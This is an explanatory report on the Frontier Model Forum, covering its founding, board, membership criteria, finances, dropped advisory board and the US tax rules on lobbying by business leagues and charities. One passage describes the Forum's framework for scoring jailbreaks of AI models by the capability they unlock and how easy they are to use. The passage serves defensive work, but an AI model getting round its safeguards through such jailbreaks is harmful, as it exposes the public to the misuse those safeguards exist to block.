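# Industry-funded non-profit bodies for frontier AI safety: how they are governed, what limits their lobbying, and what they contribute

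## What are industry-funded safety bodies, and why did AI companies create them?

An industry-funded safety body is a non-profit organisation that companies in the same industry fund to work on making their products safer. In artificial intelligence, the main one is the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its funding comes from these companies' fees. The Forum publishes guidance on how to test and secure the most capable AI models, supports outside research, and runs a channel for members to warn one another about threats.

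These firms compete hard, but they have several reasons to work together on safety. They share some risks, since a serious accident or attack involving one company's model could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. They also have technical knowledge that nobody outside the companies has. A common body gives them a way to influence regulation too, whether they hope to shape the rules or to persuade governments that rules are unnecessary.

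### What counts as frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, writing software or answering questions about virology. As companies release more capable models, older ones stop counting as frontier AI.

That makes it difficult to attach a legal duty to the label, so legislators have mostly used computing power instead, which gives them a fixed threshold. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in EU law and 10^26, ten times higher, in the laws of California and New York. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single elementary calculation, and the thresholds count the operations used to train a model.

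For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

A model can qualify without being the best in the world. If one company releases the strongest model yet in June and a rival releases a somewhat weaker one in July, the rival's model still counts, provided it beats every model that has been in wide use since the previous July or earlier. It stops counting once a better model has been in wide use for a full year. The Forum says it deliberately drew the definition wider than the current state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. The wording leaves room for judgement because two models can rank differently on different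 benchmarks.

In their joint announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other three founders first defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every model already on the market, including the founders' own, yet the companies opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models. The 12-month rule later fixed this problem.

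### The founding

The four companies announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, in a year when AI had become a political subject. In March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in building giant AI systems (Dallas Innovates, *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI To Launch AI Frontier Model Forum*). In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that he would welcome "regulatory interventions". In July, days before the Forum appeared, the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI safety. The Forum's four founders agreed to them, as did Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Fortune).

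The founders gave the Forum four aims:

- to advance AI safety research, including "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety";
- to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology;
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support applications of AI to large social problems, with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as the examples.

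The companies also set out a programme for the first year, covering best practices, research and information sharing. The research would include adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone is trying to trick it) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), among other technical fields. The companies promised a strong early focus on a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models, and an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds to guide strategy. The programme included nothing on climate or cancer, so the fourth aim had no plan of work at launch.

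The founders wrote openly that they wanted to "support and feed into" government processes, and they named the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's work and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Confino went further and described the new body as a trade organisation formed to help craft regulation, perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that companies will always know more than regulators about how they built a model and what data went into it, so lawmakers have little choice but to listen. He thought lawmakers should listen warily, because company representatives speak on behalf of shareholders. He also put the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers and not on the companies, which is convenient for the companies, though he pointed out that only the regulator can make a rule.

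The Forum's next steps are better evidence of a link to regulation. In October 2023 it named its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. On the same day it launched the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million for outside research from the four companies and several philanthropic donors. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling a White House commitment to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in the companies' systems. So one of the Forum's functions from its first months was to carry out promises its members had made to a government that had not yet legislated. This is compatible with a sincere interest in safety, but it also means that the Forum's record bears on whether voluntary promises are enough,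 a question in which its members have a large commercial stake.

Futurism, in *Extracurricular Clubhouse*, called the body "mostly symbolic", arguing that no government could enforce its rules through fines or prosecutions. It also noted that Meta was not a member.

Meta and Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. According to the Forum, both had to show that they were building towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. The Forum then included six of the seven companies that had made the White House commitments, all but Inflection. A 2025 version of the Forum's *Membership* page lists the same six firms and gives fuller entry criteria, including a commitment to fund the work for at least three years.

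### What the Forum does now

The Forum now states three core mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information.

Most of the visible output falls under the first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, in a version that runs to the end of July 2026, lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, along with comments to US government agencies. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for scoring jailbreaks, which are reproducible tricks for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and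 to discover. A common scale is meant to keep companies from rating the same jailbreak differently and spending their time patching less dangerous ones.

The Forum supports the AI Safety Fund under its second mandate. It has managed the fund directly since the first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Under the third mandate, the Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

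The Forum says it focuses primarily on significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats. The fear is that a model could give would-be attackers expertise they now lack, such as how to overcome the practical difficulties of working with a virus, or could speed up attacks on computer systems.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) divides the Forum's work into four streams. AI-Bio covers biological misuse. AI-Cyber covers how models can help attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, while AI Security covers protecting the models themselves from thieves and hostile states. The fourth stream covers frontier AI frameworks, the published rules in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. No stream is devoted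 to the danger that a model might act on its own in harmful ways, but "model autonomy" is among the capabilities that members have agreed to share information about.

### What changed after 2023

The fourth aim is the clearest loss. The Frontier Model Forum repeated it when it appointed Meserole in October 2023, but by September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page had dropped it and listed three aims close to the present mandates. A trace survives in the phrase about AI meeting "society's most pressing needs", and the Forum did publish a brief on AI for cyber defence in November 2024. No title on its publications list mentions climate or cancer, while seven of the 18 issue briefs have biology, CBRN or cyber in their titles.

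Dropping this aim seems reasonable. Companies have strong commercial reasons to develop medical and climate applications without a safety body's help, and there was never a programme to pursue the aim.

It matters more that the Forum has narrowed the risks it focuses on. In 2023 the founders spoke of safety practices for "a wide range of potential risks", and of "trust and safety risks", a phrase that technology companies use for everyday harms such as abuse and fraud. The 2024 page referred to public safety and critical infrastructure, and the current one adds security and names the weapons. The stated focus does not include discrimination, privacy, the effects of AI on jobs, or the 2023 aim of helping the public understand the technology. The narrower focus is defensible, because developers' private knowledge is most useful for preventing catastrophic misuse, and rivals can most easily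 agree on it. Advice on catastrophic misuse is also the least likely to interfere with the members' ordinary business. The Forum's public account of its scope does not explain the change, so it is unclear from the wording alone which consideration weighed more.

There is also little sign that the Forum has kept two specific promises, to set up an advisory board and to create a public library of tests. In July 2023 the founders said they would set up the board "over the coming months", and they repeated the promise in October. In September 2024 the Forum still described such a board as a future plan, now as a global one that would include academia and civil society. Its current description of its governance mentions only an executive director and an operating board of member representatives. Its publications list contains taxonomies and reports about testing but no library. The closest thing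 to one is probably the work of researchers with grants from the AI Safety Fund, some of whom have built benchmarks.

The 2024 page gave the Frontier Model Forum's second aim as advancing "independent research and science", but the corresponding mandate on the current mission page omits the word "independent". This may reflect uneven editing rather than a retreat from independent research, because an August 2026 version of the Forum's home page still lists "Advance science and independent research" as the second mandate.

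### How it compares with other bodies

When they announced the Forum, the founders named two organisations they hoped to work with, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. The Partnership on AI brings companies together with universities and civil-society groups to discuss responsible use of AI. MLCommons is an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks that measure the performance of AI hardware and software. Two other types of body are research non-profits such as METR, which tests what frontier models can do, and trade associations, which lobby for technology companies. The first row of the table gives the Forum's own account of itself. The other rows give the usual pattern for each type, though a particular body may differ.

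| Type of body | Legal form in the US | Who pays | Who governs | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry safety body: Frontier Model Forum | 501(c)(6) business league | Member firms, through fees | Operating board of member representatives | States that it does not |
| Multi-stakeholder charity, such as the Partnership on AI | 501(c)(3) charity | Companies and philanthropic donors | Board that mixes companies with non-profits and academics | Only within the limits for charities |
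| Technical consortium, such as MLCommons | Membership non-profit, often a 501(c)(6) | Members, through dues | Directors drawn largely from members | Seldom a main activity |
| Trade association that lobbies | 501(c)(6) business league | Member companies, through dues | Board of member executives | Yes, as a central purpose |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | 501(c)(3) charity | Mostly philanthropic donors | Its own directors, without seats for developers | Only within the limits for charities |

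The Forum is formally most similar to a lobbying trade association, with the same tax category, source of income and type of board. It differs in its statement about lobbying and the technical nature of its work. Its subject matter is much closer to METR's, since both deal with dangerous capabilities and how to measure them.

The companies did not say directly in 2023 why they wanted a new body when the Partnership on AI and MLCommons already existed. The most likely reason is that they wanted a small membership. Half a dozen developers can discuss an unpatched weakness in their models with some confidence that it will stay private, which would be difficult in a body that also admits campaigners, academics and customers. The drawback is that those outsiders have no vote on what the Forum studies or publishes.

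In May 2024 the Forum could call itself the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models, but it is no longer the only one. *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia leads an Open Secure AI Alliance of more than 120 members, including Microsoft and Amazon. The alliance and the Linux Foundation have proposed a scheme for confidentially sharing security incidents and near misses that involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The scheme overlaps with the Forum's third mandate but would serve a far larger group.

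Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a more ambitious plan. They intend to set up a separate standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

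## Who controls the Frontier Model Forum, and who pays for it?

The six member firms control the Forum and supply its operating income. Each firm appoints one director to the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. He runs a small staff that organises the workstreams. Specialists from the member firms do much of the technical work in these workstreams, which gives the firms influence beyond their board seats.

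### The board and the staff

Much of the public information about the Forum's formal structure comes from Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authority. The Forum's first return, republished on the website Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. In it the Forum, a Delaware corporation, reported one class of voting members, each of which can appoint one director. It also reported that the board's decisions do not need the members' approval, but this makes little practical difference because almost every director works for a member.

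Meserole apparently also had a vote in that first year, since the return lists five voting directors, which matches Meserole plus one person from each of the four founders. It lists four of the five as independent. On Form 990, independence depends on a director's pay from and dealings with the organisation filing the return, so a Microsoft executive can count as independent of the Forum while representing a company that funds it.

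The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 annual report lists six board members, one for each firm, and Meserole is not among them.

| Board member | Firm | Position at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Michael Sellitto | Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Owen Larter | Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
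| Polina Zvyagina | Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Going by their titles, four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, and none runs a safety research team. That is reasonable for a board that has to decide how rivals cooperate and what they say in public, but it also means that several of the people overseeing a technical body have jobs that involve promoting their employers' interests to governments.

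The company directors probably leave most daily decisions to Meserole. The first return lists each director as working one unpaid hour a week on Forum business, and Meserole as working 40. The directors can still limit what he does, since he answers to them and their firms fund the Forum.

He had no staff until March 2024, when the Forum hired its next employee. It has hired more people since, but its annual report gives no headcount. The report lists four workstreams. By June 2026 there were five, and the menu on the Forum's *Updates* page included one on AI and nuclear risks.

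Employees of the member firms appear to do much of the Frontier Model Forum's writing. When the Forum released its jailbreak rating framework in November 2026, Anthropic's head of public affairs, Sarah Heck, thanked the "security experts across member companies who put this together". Outside specialists also take part in some of the work. The AI-Bio workstream, for example, has held regular meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies.

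### What the Forum does not publish

In its launch material, the Frontier Model Forum promised a charter and arrangements for governance and funding. It does not appear to have published the charter, its bylaws, or its board's voting rules and minutes. The minutes do exist, because the Forum confirmed in its first return that it documents board and committee meetings.

On Form 990, the Forum also had to say whether it made its governing documents available to the public. It replied that it had spent the year developing them and had recently added information about membership, governance and its mandate to its website. It planned "to do more" the following year. In September 2026, the governance text on its mission page was still a short summary that gave the Forum's legal form, founding year and statement on lobbying, named Meserole, and mentioned that the operating board existed.

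The voting rule is probably the most important of the details that outsiders cannot see. If the six directors decide by simple majority, four firms can publish a report that the other two dislike, and three could do so with Meserole's support if he still votes. If the decision must be unanimous, any one firm can block the report.

### What a company must do to join

The Frontier Model Forum drew up its membership criteria and application process in its first year. The June 2025 version of its membership page sets out what a company must show to join.

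An applicant to the Forum must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier AI models. Because of the "or", a company that mainly offers other developers' models to its customers could qualify. The introduction to the page that sets out this requirement has a stricter test, as it refers to firms that can "develop and deploy" such systems. This difference gives the Forum some room to choose whom it admits.

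To meet the safety record requirement, the company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It must show that it reviews the safety of models throughout their life, through processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The references to society are a little odd now that the Forum concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

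These criteria are less demanding than they may sound. A company needs a process that could delay a model, but does not have to show that the process has ever done so. It has to publish guidelines, but the criteria set no minimum standard for their content, and published rules can be weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions. Four of those five developers are members of the Forum or belong to a company that is.

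A member must support the Forum's mission by committing to take part in its workshops and activities. A company can easily make this promise, and the criteria do not specify how many staff it must provide or what information it must share.

Each member company must commit to help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. This gives Meserole and his staff some protection, because a firm that disliked one of their reports should not be able to stop paying the next month. How much protection depends on the membership agreement, which is not public.

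The criteria cover only admission. They include no procedure for checking that a firm still meets them after it joins, or for removing one that does not. They also don't specify who judges applications, though it is presumably the existing members or the staff who work for them.

### Developers outside the Forum

All six members of the Forum are American. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a frontier safety policy, and half of them are Forum members. The other six are xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot; the chipmaker Nvidia; the American start-up Magic; Canada's Cohere; South Korea's Naver; and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

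xAI is the most notable absence. It trains large general-purpose models of its own and has a published framework, so it would seem to satisfy the capability test and at least part of the safety test. Neither the Forum nor xAI appears to have explained why it is not a member. It may never have applied, or may not want to share information with competitors. The members may also have doubts about its safety record. The same uncertainty applies to the other five. The Forum's news list shows no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

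These gaps limit what the members can achieve by agreeing among themselves. A practice that all six adopt does not protect against a dangerous model from a seventh company, and any member that accepts a costly precaution has to consider rivals that have not accepted it.

### Income, spending and reserves

The Forum has published or filed figures for two years. Its first return covers the year to June 2024 in detail, while its annual report gives only income and percentages for the following year. The return labels the first year FY 2023, but the annual report seems to label it FY2024, since its income figure for FY2024 matches the one in the return.

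| | July 2023 to June 2024 | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $2,001,096 | $3,000,000 |
| Spending | $1,026,420 | No total in the annual report |
| Share spent on programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Share spent on administration | 42% | 35% |
| Share spent on development | 3% | 4% |
| Net assets at year end | $974,676 | No figure in the annual report |

Membership dues made up all but $1,096 of the first year's income. The Forum does not publish a list of fees, but the totals suggest that every firm pays the same amount:

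- $2,000,000 ÷ 4 founding members = $500,000 each
- $3,000,000 ÷ 6 members = $500,000 each

Amazon and Meta joined only six weeks before the end of the first year, so they plausibly started paying in the second. The Forum was also waiting to receive exactly $500,000 when the first year ended, which would be one firm's fee. If the fees are equal, Amazon cannot claim more influence than the much smaller Anthropic on the basis of paying more. The Forum would also lose a sixth of its income if one firm left.

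The Forum spent much of its first year's money on setting up the organisation. It spent $401,888 on pay and benefits, $202,278 on legal fees, $165,105 on advertising and $73,882 on travel. Advertising cost about twice as much as wages for staff other than Meserole, which came to $80,833. The Forum made no grants from this budget because the Meridian Institute then held the AI Safety Fund's money.

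The return gives Meserole's pay as $88,172 in the list of directors and $288,172 in the list of expenses, probably because the two amounts cover different periods. Form 990 reports individuals' pay by calendar year, so the smaller amount would cover his appointment in October 2023 through that December, while the expenses run to the following June. The $200,000 difference would fit a salary of $400,000 a year for the first half of 2024. According to the return, independent people set his salary using data on comparable jobs.

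The Forum's net assets of $974,676 looked healthy for a new body, equalling about 11 months of spending at the first year's rate. Only $403,356 of this was in cash and savings, enough for less than five months at that rate, and monthly costs must have risen as the Forum hired more people. The Forum could survive a late payment, but it could not operate for long against its members' wishes. An accounting firm prepared the return, but nobody had independently audited the accounts.

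A second return, for the year to June 2025, should have followed, but in June 2026 Siviq had only the first. Until the second is available, outsiders cannot work out how much the Forum spent in its second year, what it paid its staff or whether its reserves grew.

The budget is tiny next to what the members spend. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppose, to be cautious, that they spent only $10 billion each, and leave out Anthropic and OpenAI entirely:

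$3,000,000 ÷ $40,000,000,000 = 0.000075, or 0.0075%

That is less than one cent in every $100, and the real share must be smaller still. It excludes the companies' internal safety teams, the time their employees give to the Forum and their contributions to the AI Safety Fund, so it understates what they spend on safety. Writing shared guidance is also fairly cheap, so the work can be good even on a small budget. But the small budget makes the Forum depend on its members for knowledge as well as money. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in total, $3 million would pay for 12 people and nothing else. A body of that size can compare and edit what six companies know, but would struggle to check their claims by running its own tests on their models.

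### The advisory board

The founders' plan for bringing outsiders into this structure was the advisory board, which has since disappeared from the Forum's account of its governance.

The board's proposed role had already weakened before that. In 2023 it was to "help guide" the Forum's strategy and priorities, but by September 2024 the Forum expected it only to inform the work. Neither text gave the board a vote, a budget or a right to see confidential material.

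The Frontier Model Forum's advisory board almost certainly never met. The Forum's news list has 13 entries from July 2023 to February 2026, covering appointments, grants, new members and agreements, and none announces an advisory board or anyone's appointment to one. The first tax return lists the year's achievements as issue briefs, working groups, membership criteria and hiring. The 2025 annual report names the operating board and includes general thanks to outside experts, but it doesn't mention advisers either. A board could have met privately without leaving a record, but that would be strange, since much of the value of such a board comes from the public knowing who is on it.

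The Forum does not seem to have explained the change. It may have found occasional consultation with specialists more useful than a standing board of eminent people. A biosafety expert in a working group can correct a technical mistake that a general adviser would miss. But the Forum chooses when to invite that expert and what to ask. A standing board could have raised subjects the companies preferred to avoid, and its members could have resigned publicly if the companies ignored them.

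### What an outsider could do about a suppressed finding

A working group could discover that a safeguard used by all six companies fails against a cheap and simple attack, and the operating board could decide not to publish the finding. Outsiders would probably never hear of it, because the minutes are private. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened.

The board might also have a good reason not to publish the weakness, since doing so could help attackers before the companies had fixed it. The Forum has already considered this problem in biology. Its March 2025 brief proposes three tiers for the results of safety evaluations: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. The annual report describes the scheme as preliminary thinking across the member firms. The scheme is sensible as far as it goes, but it lets the companies decide which of their own results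 are too dangerous to release. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment.

An outsider who did find out would have few formal options. Only the members appoint directors, and the Forum has no published procedure for complaints or appeals. Delaware law lets the members of a corporation inspect its records for a proper purpose, but gives the general public no such right. Anyone can ask for the tax return, which would show how much the Forum spent but not what it found. Outsiders can sometimes comment on the Forum's work. For instance, it is accepting comments on the jailbreak framework until 21 December 2026 and plans to review them "in consultation with our members", so the companies help decide what happens next.

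Informal pressure seems more promising, but it depends on someone outside the board already knowing or guessing what the board has withheld. An employee could speak to a journalist, although the Forum reported in its first return that it had no whistleblower policy. It had only just begun hiring then and may have adopted one since. A member firm could publish the finding itself, and would be more likely to if a rival had more to lose, but in the imagined case the finding would embarrass all six. Independent researchers might discover the same weakness. Congress could also ask about it. The Forum testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026, and congressional committees can demand documents if they have reason to suspect that something is missing.

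### The case for company control

There are good reasons to give the companies a large role. Their employees know how frontier models behave before release, which safeguards have failed and what a proposed test would cost to run. Academics and campaigners can learn some of this from published work, but usually later and in less detail. Without the developers, a safety body could easily recommend tests that nobody can carry out.

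Confidentiality is probably another reason the Forum has few members. A company may say less about a weakness in its models if those listening include a competitor's critic, a journalist's source or an official who might open an investigation.

Companies are also more likely to act on advice they helped to write. The Forum cannot fine anyone, so its guidance works only if engineers and executives choose to follow it. When the Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds in May 2025, it presented them as an emerging industry consensus. Six developers that already agree on roughly when a model needs stronger safeguards can put that into practice much faster than six that dislike an outsider's proposal. But a consensus may go no further than its most reluctant participant will accept, particularly if every firm has a veto.

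These arguments justify company involvement better than they justify a board with no outsiders. Engineers could contribute their expertise through working groups no matter who sat on the board. The firms could share sensitive warnings only with each other while outside directors oversaw the budget, the research agenda and decisions about publication. The argument about willingness to act is harder to answer, since companies might lose interest in a body that could publish against their wishes. But they could have appointed an advisory board at very little risk, because it would have had no power to overrule them. They could also publish the bylaws without revealing any vulnerabilities.

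## What does US tax law require, and what is only a promise?

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league, so US tax law sets no fixed limit on its lobbying, provided that the lobbying serves its industry's common interest. Its statement that it "does not engage in lobbying" is therefore a voluntary commitment, which it could abandon without losing its tax exemption.

Readers can easily get the mistaken impression that the Frontier Model Forum's legal form prevents it from lobbying. In its governance summary, the Forum states its legal form in one sentence and says in the next that it does not lobby. Many people also think all non-profits are charities, and charities do face limits on lobbying.

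In 1961 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, exempted an association that could achieve its aims only through legislation and did nothing but advocate for it. In its ruling, which Tax Notes reproduces, the IRS found no statute or regulation that required a business league to stay out of legislation. The IRS (2006) later repeated that a league may lobby as its only activity, as long as the legislation is germane to its members' common business interest. A league of AI developers could spend all year lobbying on a bill about model testing. It would have a weaker claim to exemption if it spent the year helping one member get permission for a data centre.

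### What makes an organisation a business league

Section 501(c)(6) of the U.S. Code is brief. It exempts business leagues, along with chambers of commerce and professional football leagues, if they are not organised for profit and their earnings do not benefit private individuals. A Treasury regulation, in the eCFR's *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade*, and the IRS's *Exemption requirements* fill in the tests:

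- The members must have a common business interest, and the league's purpose must be to promote it.
- The league's activities must aim to improve business conditions in one or more lines of business.
- No part of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual, which tax lawyers call private inurement.
- It must not run an ordinary commercial business or exist mainly to perform particular services for individual firms.
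- It must receive meaningful support from its members.

The inurement test does not stop a league from paying salaries or building up reserves. The Forum can pay its executive director a reasonable salary, but it cannot distribute a surplus to Amazon, Google and the other member firms like dividends.

The line-of-business test is harder for a small organisation to meet. According to an IRS training text, the Supreme Court agreed with the IRS in 1979 that promoting only "a segment of a line of business" is not enough. The case, *National Muffler Dealers Association*, involved dealers who sold a single brand, Midas, and were therefore only part of the muffler trade.

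The IRS has used the same reasoning against bodies that resemble the Forum in some ways. In *Determination Letter 1349019* (2013), it refused business league status to an organisation that planned to develop and license an internet standard for handling redacted information, with members' fees serving as royalties. The IRS concluded that the standard would mostly benefit the members rather than a whole industry, and that it could create a market for software from the founder's own company.

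In *Determination Letter 1321026* (2013), the IRS denied tax exemption to an organisation in financial services that ran a call centre and identity-theft services for participating companies and shared information with government agencies. The IRS's reasons were that the organisation was not generally open to companies in its line of business and that it provided particular services to individual members.

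The Forum also has few members and a private warning channel, but it probably passes the tests. It publishes its guidance free of charge, so xAI or a start-up can use a Forum brief on biosafety. Its wide definition of a frontier model also helps by leaving membership open to more companies. The letters are a limited guide because each covers only one organisation's status and others cannot rely on it as precedent.

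If the Forum stopped publishing and became mainly a private warning service for six companies, its exemption would therefore be in more danger than if it lobbied full time. According to an IRS audit guide, a league can lose its exemption if its primary activity is providing particular services to members. If those services are a sideline, the league may have to pay tax on the income from them. So the Forum has a tax reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep producing work that helps companies outside its membership.

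Section 501(c)(6) does not require the Forum's operating board to put the public's interests ahead of the industry's when the two conflict. The IRS does accept that a business league may advance "the interests of the community" as well as those of a trade, so the public benefits that the Forum claims to provide are compatible with its status as a league.

### The stricter rules for charities

A 501(c)(3) charity must operate exclusively for purposes listed in the U.S. Code, such as charitable, scientific and educational work. The list also includes "testing for public safety", which sounds close to what an AI safety body might do. In return for a more generous tax status, a charity must keep attempts to influence legislation to "no substantial part" of its activities and may not take part in election campaigns at all.

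The statute does not define "substantial". *Lobbying Activities of Tax-exempt Nonprofit Organizations*, a 1995 law-journal article, says the test depends on how important lobbying is to the charity's objectives and how much money, time and effort it takes compared with the charity's other activities. It also says that neither the IRS nor the courts have given reliable guidance, which makes the result hard to predict. MultiState, a compliance firm, says that people generally read the test as allowing less than 5% of activities. This is a rule of thumb drawn from court decisions, so staying below 5% does not guarantee that a charity passes the test.

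A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. If it does, it also owes a 5% tax on its lobbying spending for that year under section 4912 of the U.S. Code. Managers who agreed to the spending can owe another 5% themselves if they knew it was likely to end the charity's exemption and had no reasonable excuse.

In 1976, Congress responded to complaints about this uncertainty by adding section 501(h), which lets most charities choose a spending test instead. Churches and private foundations cannot use it. To choose the test, a charity files a one-page form, and its lobbying limit is then a dollar amount based on its exempt purpose expenditures. These are roughly what it spends on its charitable work, including administration and lobbying but not spending on a separate fundraising unit.

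For a charity that spends $10 million a year, the calculation looks like this:

| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8,500,000 | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total: $10,000,000 | | $650,000 |

These rates are still current, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's guide to the lobbying rules. The limit cannot exceed $1 million, and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* puts the spending at which a charity reaches that cap at $17 million. A charity that spends $100 million can therefore use at most 1% of its budget for lobbying. Congress has not changed the dollar amounts since 1976, so inflation has made the test much tighter.

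No more than a quarter of the allowance can go toward grassroots lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation by changing the opinions of the general public. In the example, the limit is $162,500.

Going over the limit in a single year leads to a tax and not to the loss of exemption. If the charity spent $1 million on lobbying, it would owe 25% of the excess:

- $1,000,000 − $650,000 = $350,000 over the limit
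- $350,000 × 25% = $87,500 in tax

A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period may lose its exemption, and then all of its income for that period becomes taxable.

The Forum's promise is stricter than any of these legal limits. Under section 501(h), a charity with $3 million a year to spend, which was the Forum's income in its second year, could spend $300,000 of it on lobbying. If the Forum spends nothing on lobbying, its supporters can fairly say that it does less than the law would allow a charity of the same size, although the IRS enforces the charity's limit.

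A charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all, even by publishing a statement. The congressional Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background* (2022) contrasts this with the treatment of other tax-exempt bodies. A business league, for example, may take part in campaigns as long as that is not its main activity. The Forum's promise covers only lobbying, so it does not rule out election spending. Nothing in the Forum's published work suggests any interest in elections, but it would lose nothing by extending the promise to cover them.

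### How lobbying affects the members' tax bills

The tax consequences of a league's lobbying concern who can deduct the cost. Under section 162(a) in the U.S. Code (2018), companies can deduct ordinary and necessary business expenses from their taxable income, and dues to a league normally count.

Section 162(e) makes an exception for political spending. A company cannot deduct money that it spends on:

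- influencing legislation;
- taking part in a campaign for or against a candidate;
- trying to influence the general public about elections, legislation or referendums;
- communicating directly with the most senior executive officials to influence what they do.

Research, planning and coordination for these activities count too. Companies could deduct the cost of lobbying local councils until Congress removed that exception in 2017, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

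Congress added section 6033(e) in 1993 to stop companies from getting round section 162(e) by paying a league to lobby and then deducting the dues (U.S. Code, *Returns by exempt organizations*). When a league bills its members or collects their dues, it must give them a reasonable estimate of the share that will go towards lobbying and other political spending. Members cannot deduct that share. If the league chooses not to tell them, it must pay a proxy tax on the spending.

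Suppose a league collects $10 million in dues and spends $1 million on lobbying:

- $1,000,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 10% of dues is non-deductible
- $1,000,000 × 21% = $210,000 in proxy tax if the league does not tell its members

The rate of 21% is the top federal tax rate on companies, which section 6033(e) adopts for the proxy tax.

If the league gives notice, a member that pays $500,000 in dues can deduct only $450,000. At a 21% tax rate, the lost deduction adds $10,500 to its tax bill. Across all the members, the extra tax comes to $210,000, the same as the proxy tax. The proxy tax therefore replaces the tax that members would have paid, and it has little deterrent effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Deductibility of Corporate Campaign Expenditures* describes the proxy tax as an option generally available to trade associations.

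The choice matters more when members have different tax positions. A company making a loss has no tax bill that year, so losing part of its deduction costs it little for now. It would probably prefer a notice to a proxy tax that the league pays out of everyone's dues. A profitable company may not care much either way.

A league can also owe part of the tax if it underestimates its lobbying. If the league in the example told its members that 8% of their dues was non-deductible but then spent 10% on lobbying, its notices would have left out $200,000, and it would owe $42,000 in proxy tax. The IRS can waive the tax if the league agrees to correct the error in its estimates for the next year.

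A league also cannot avoid the notice by claiming that it paid for lobbying out of conference tickets or investment income, because the law treats lobbying money as coming from dues first. If a league spends more on lobbying than it collects in dues, it carries the excess over to the following year.

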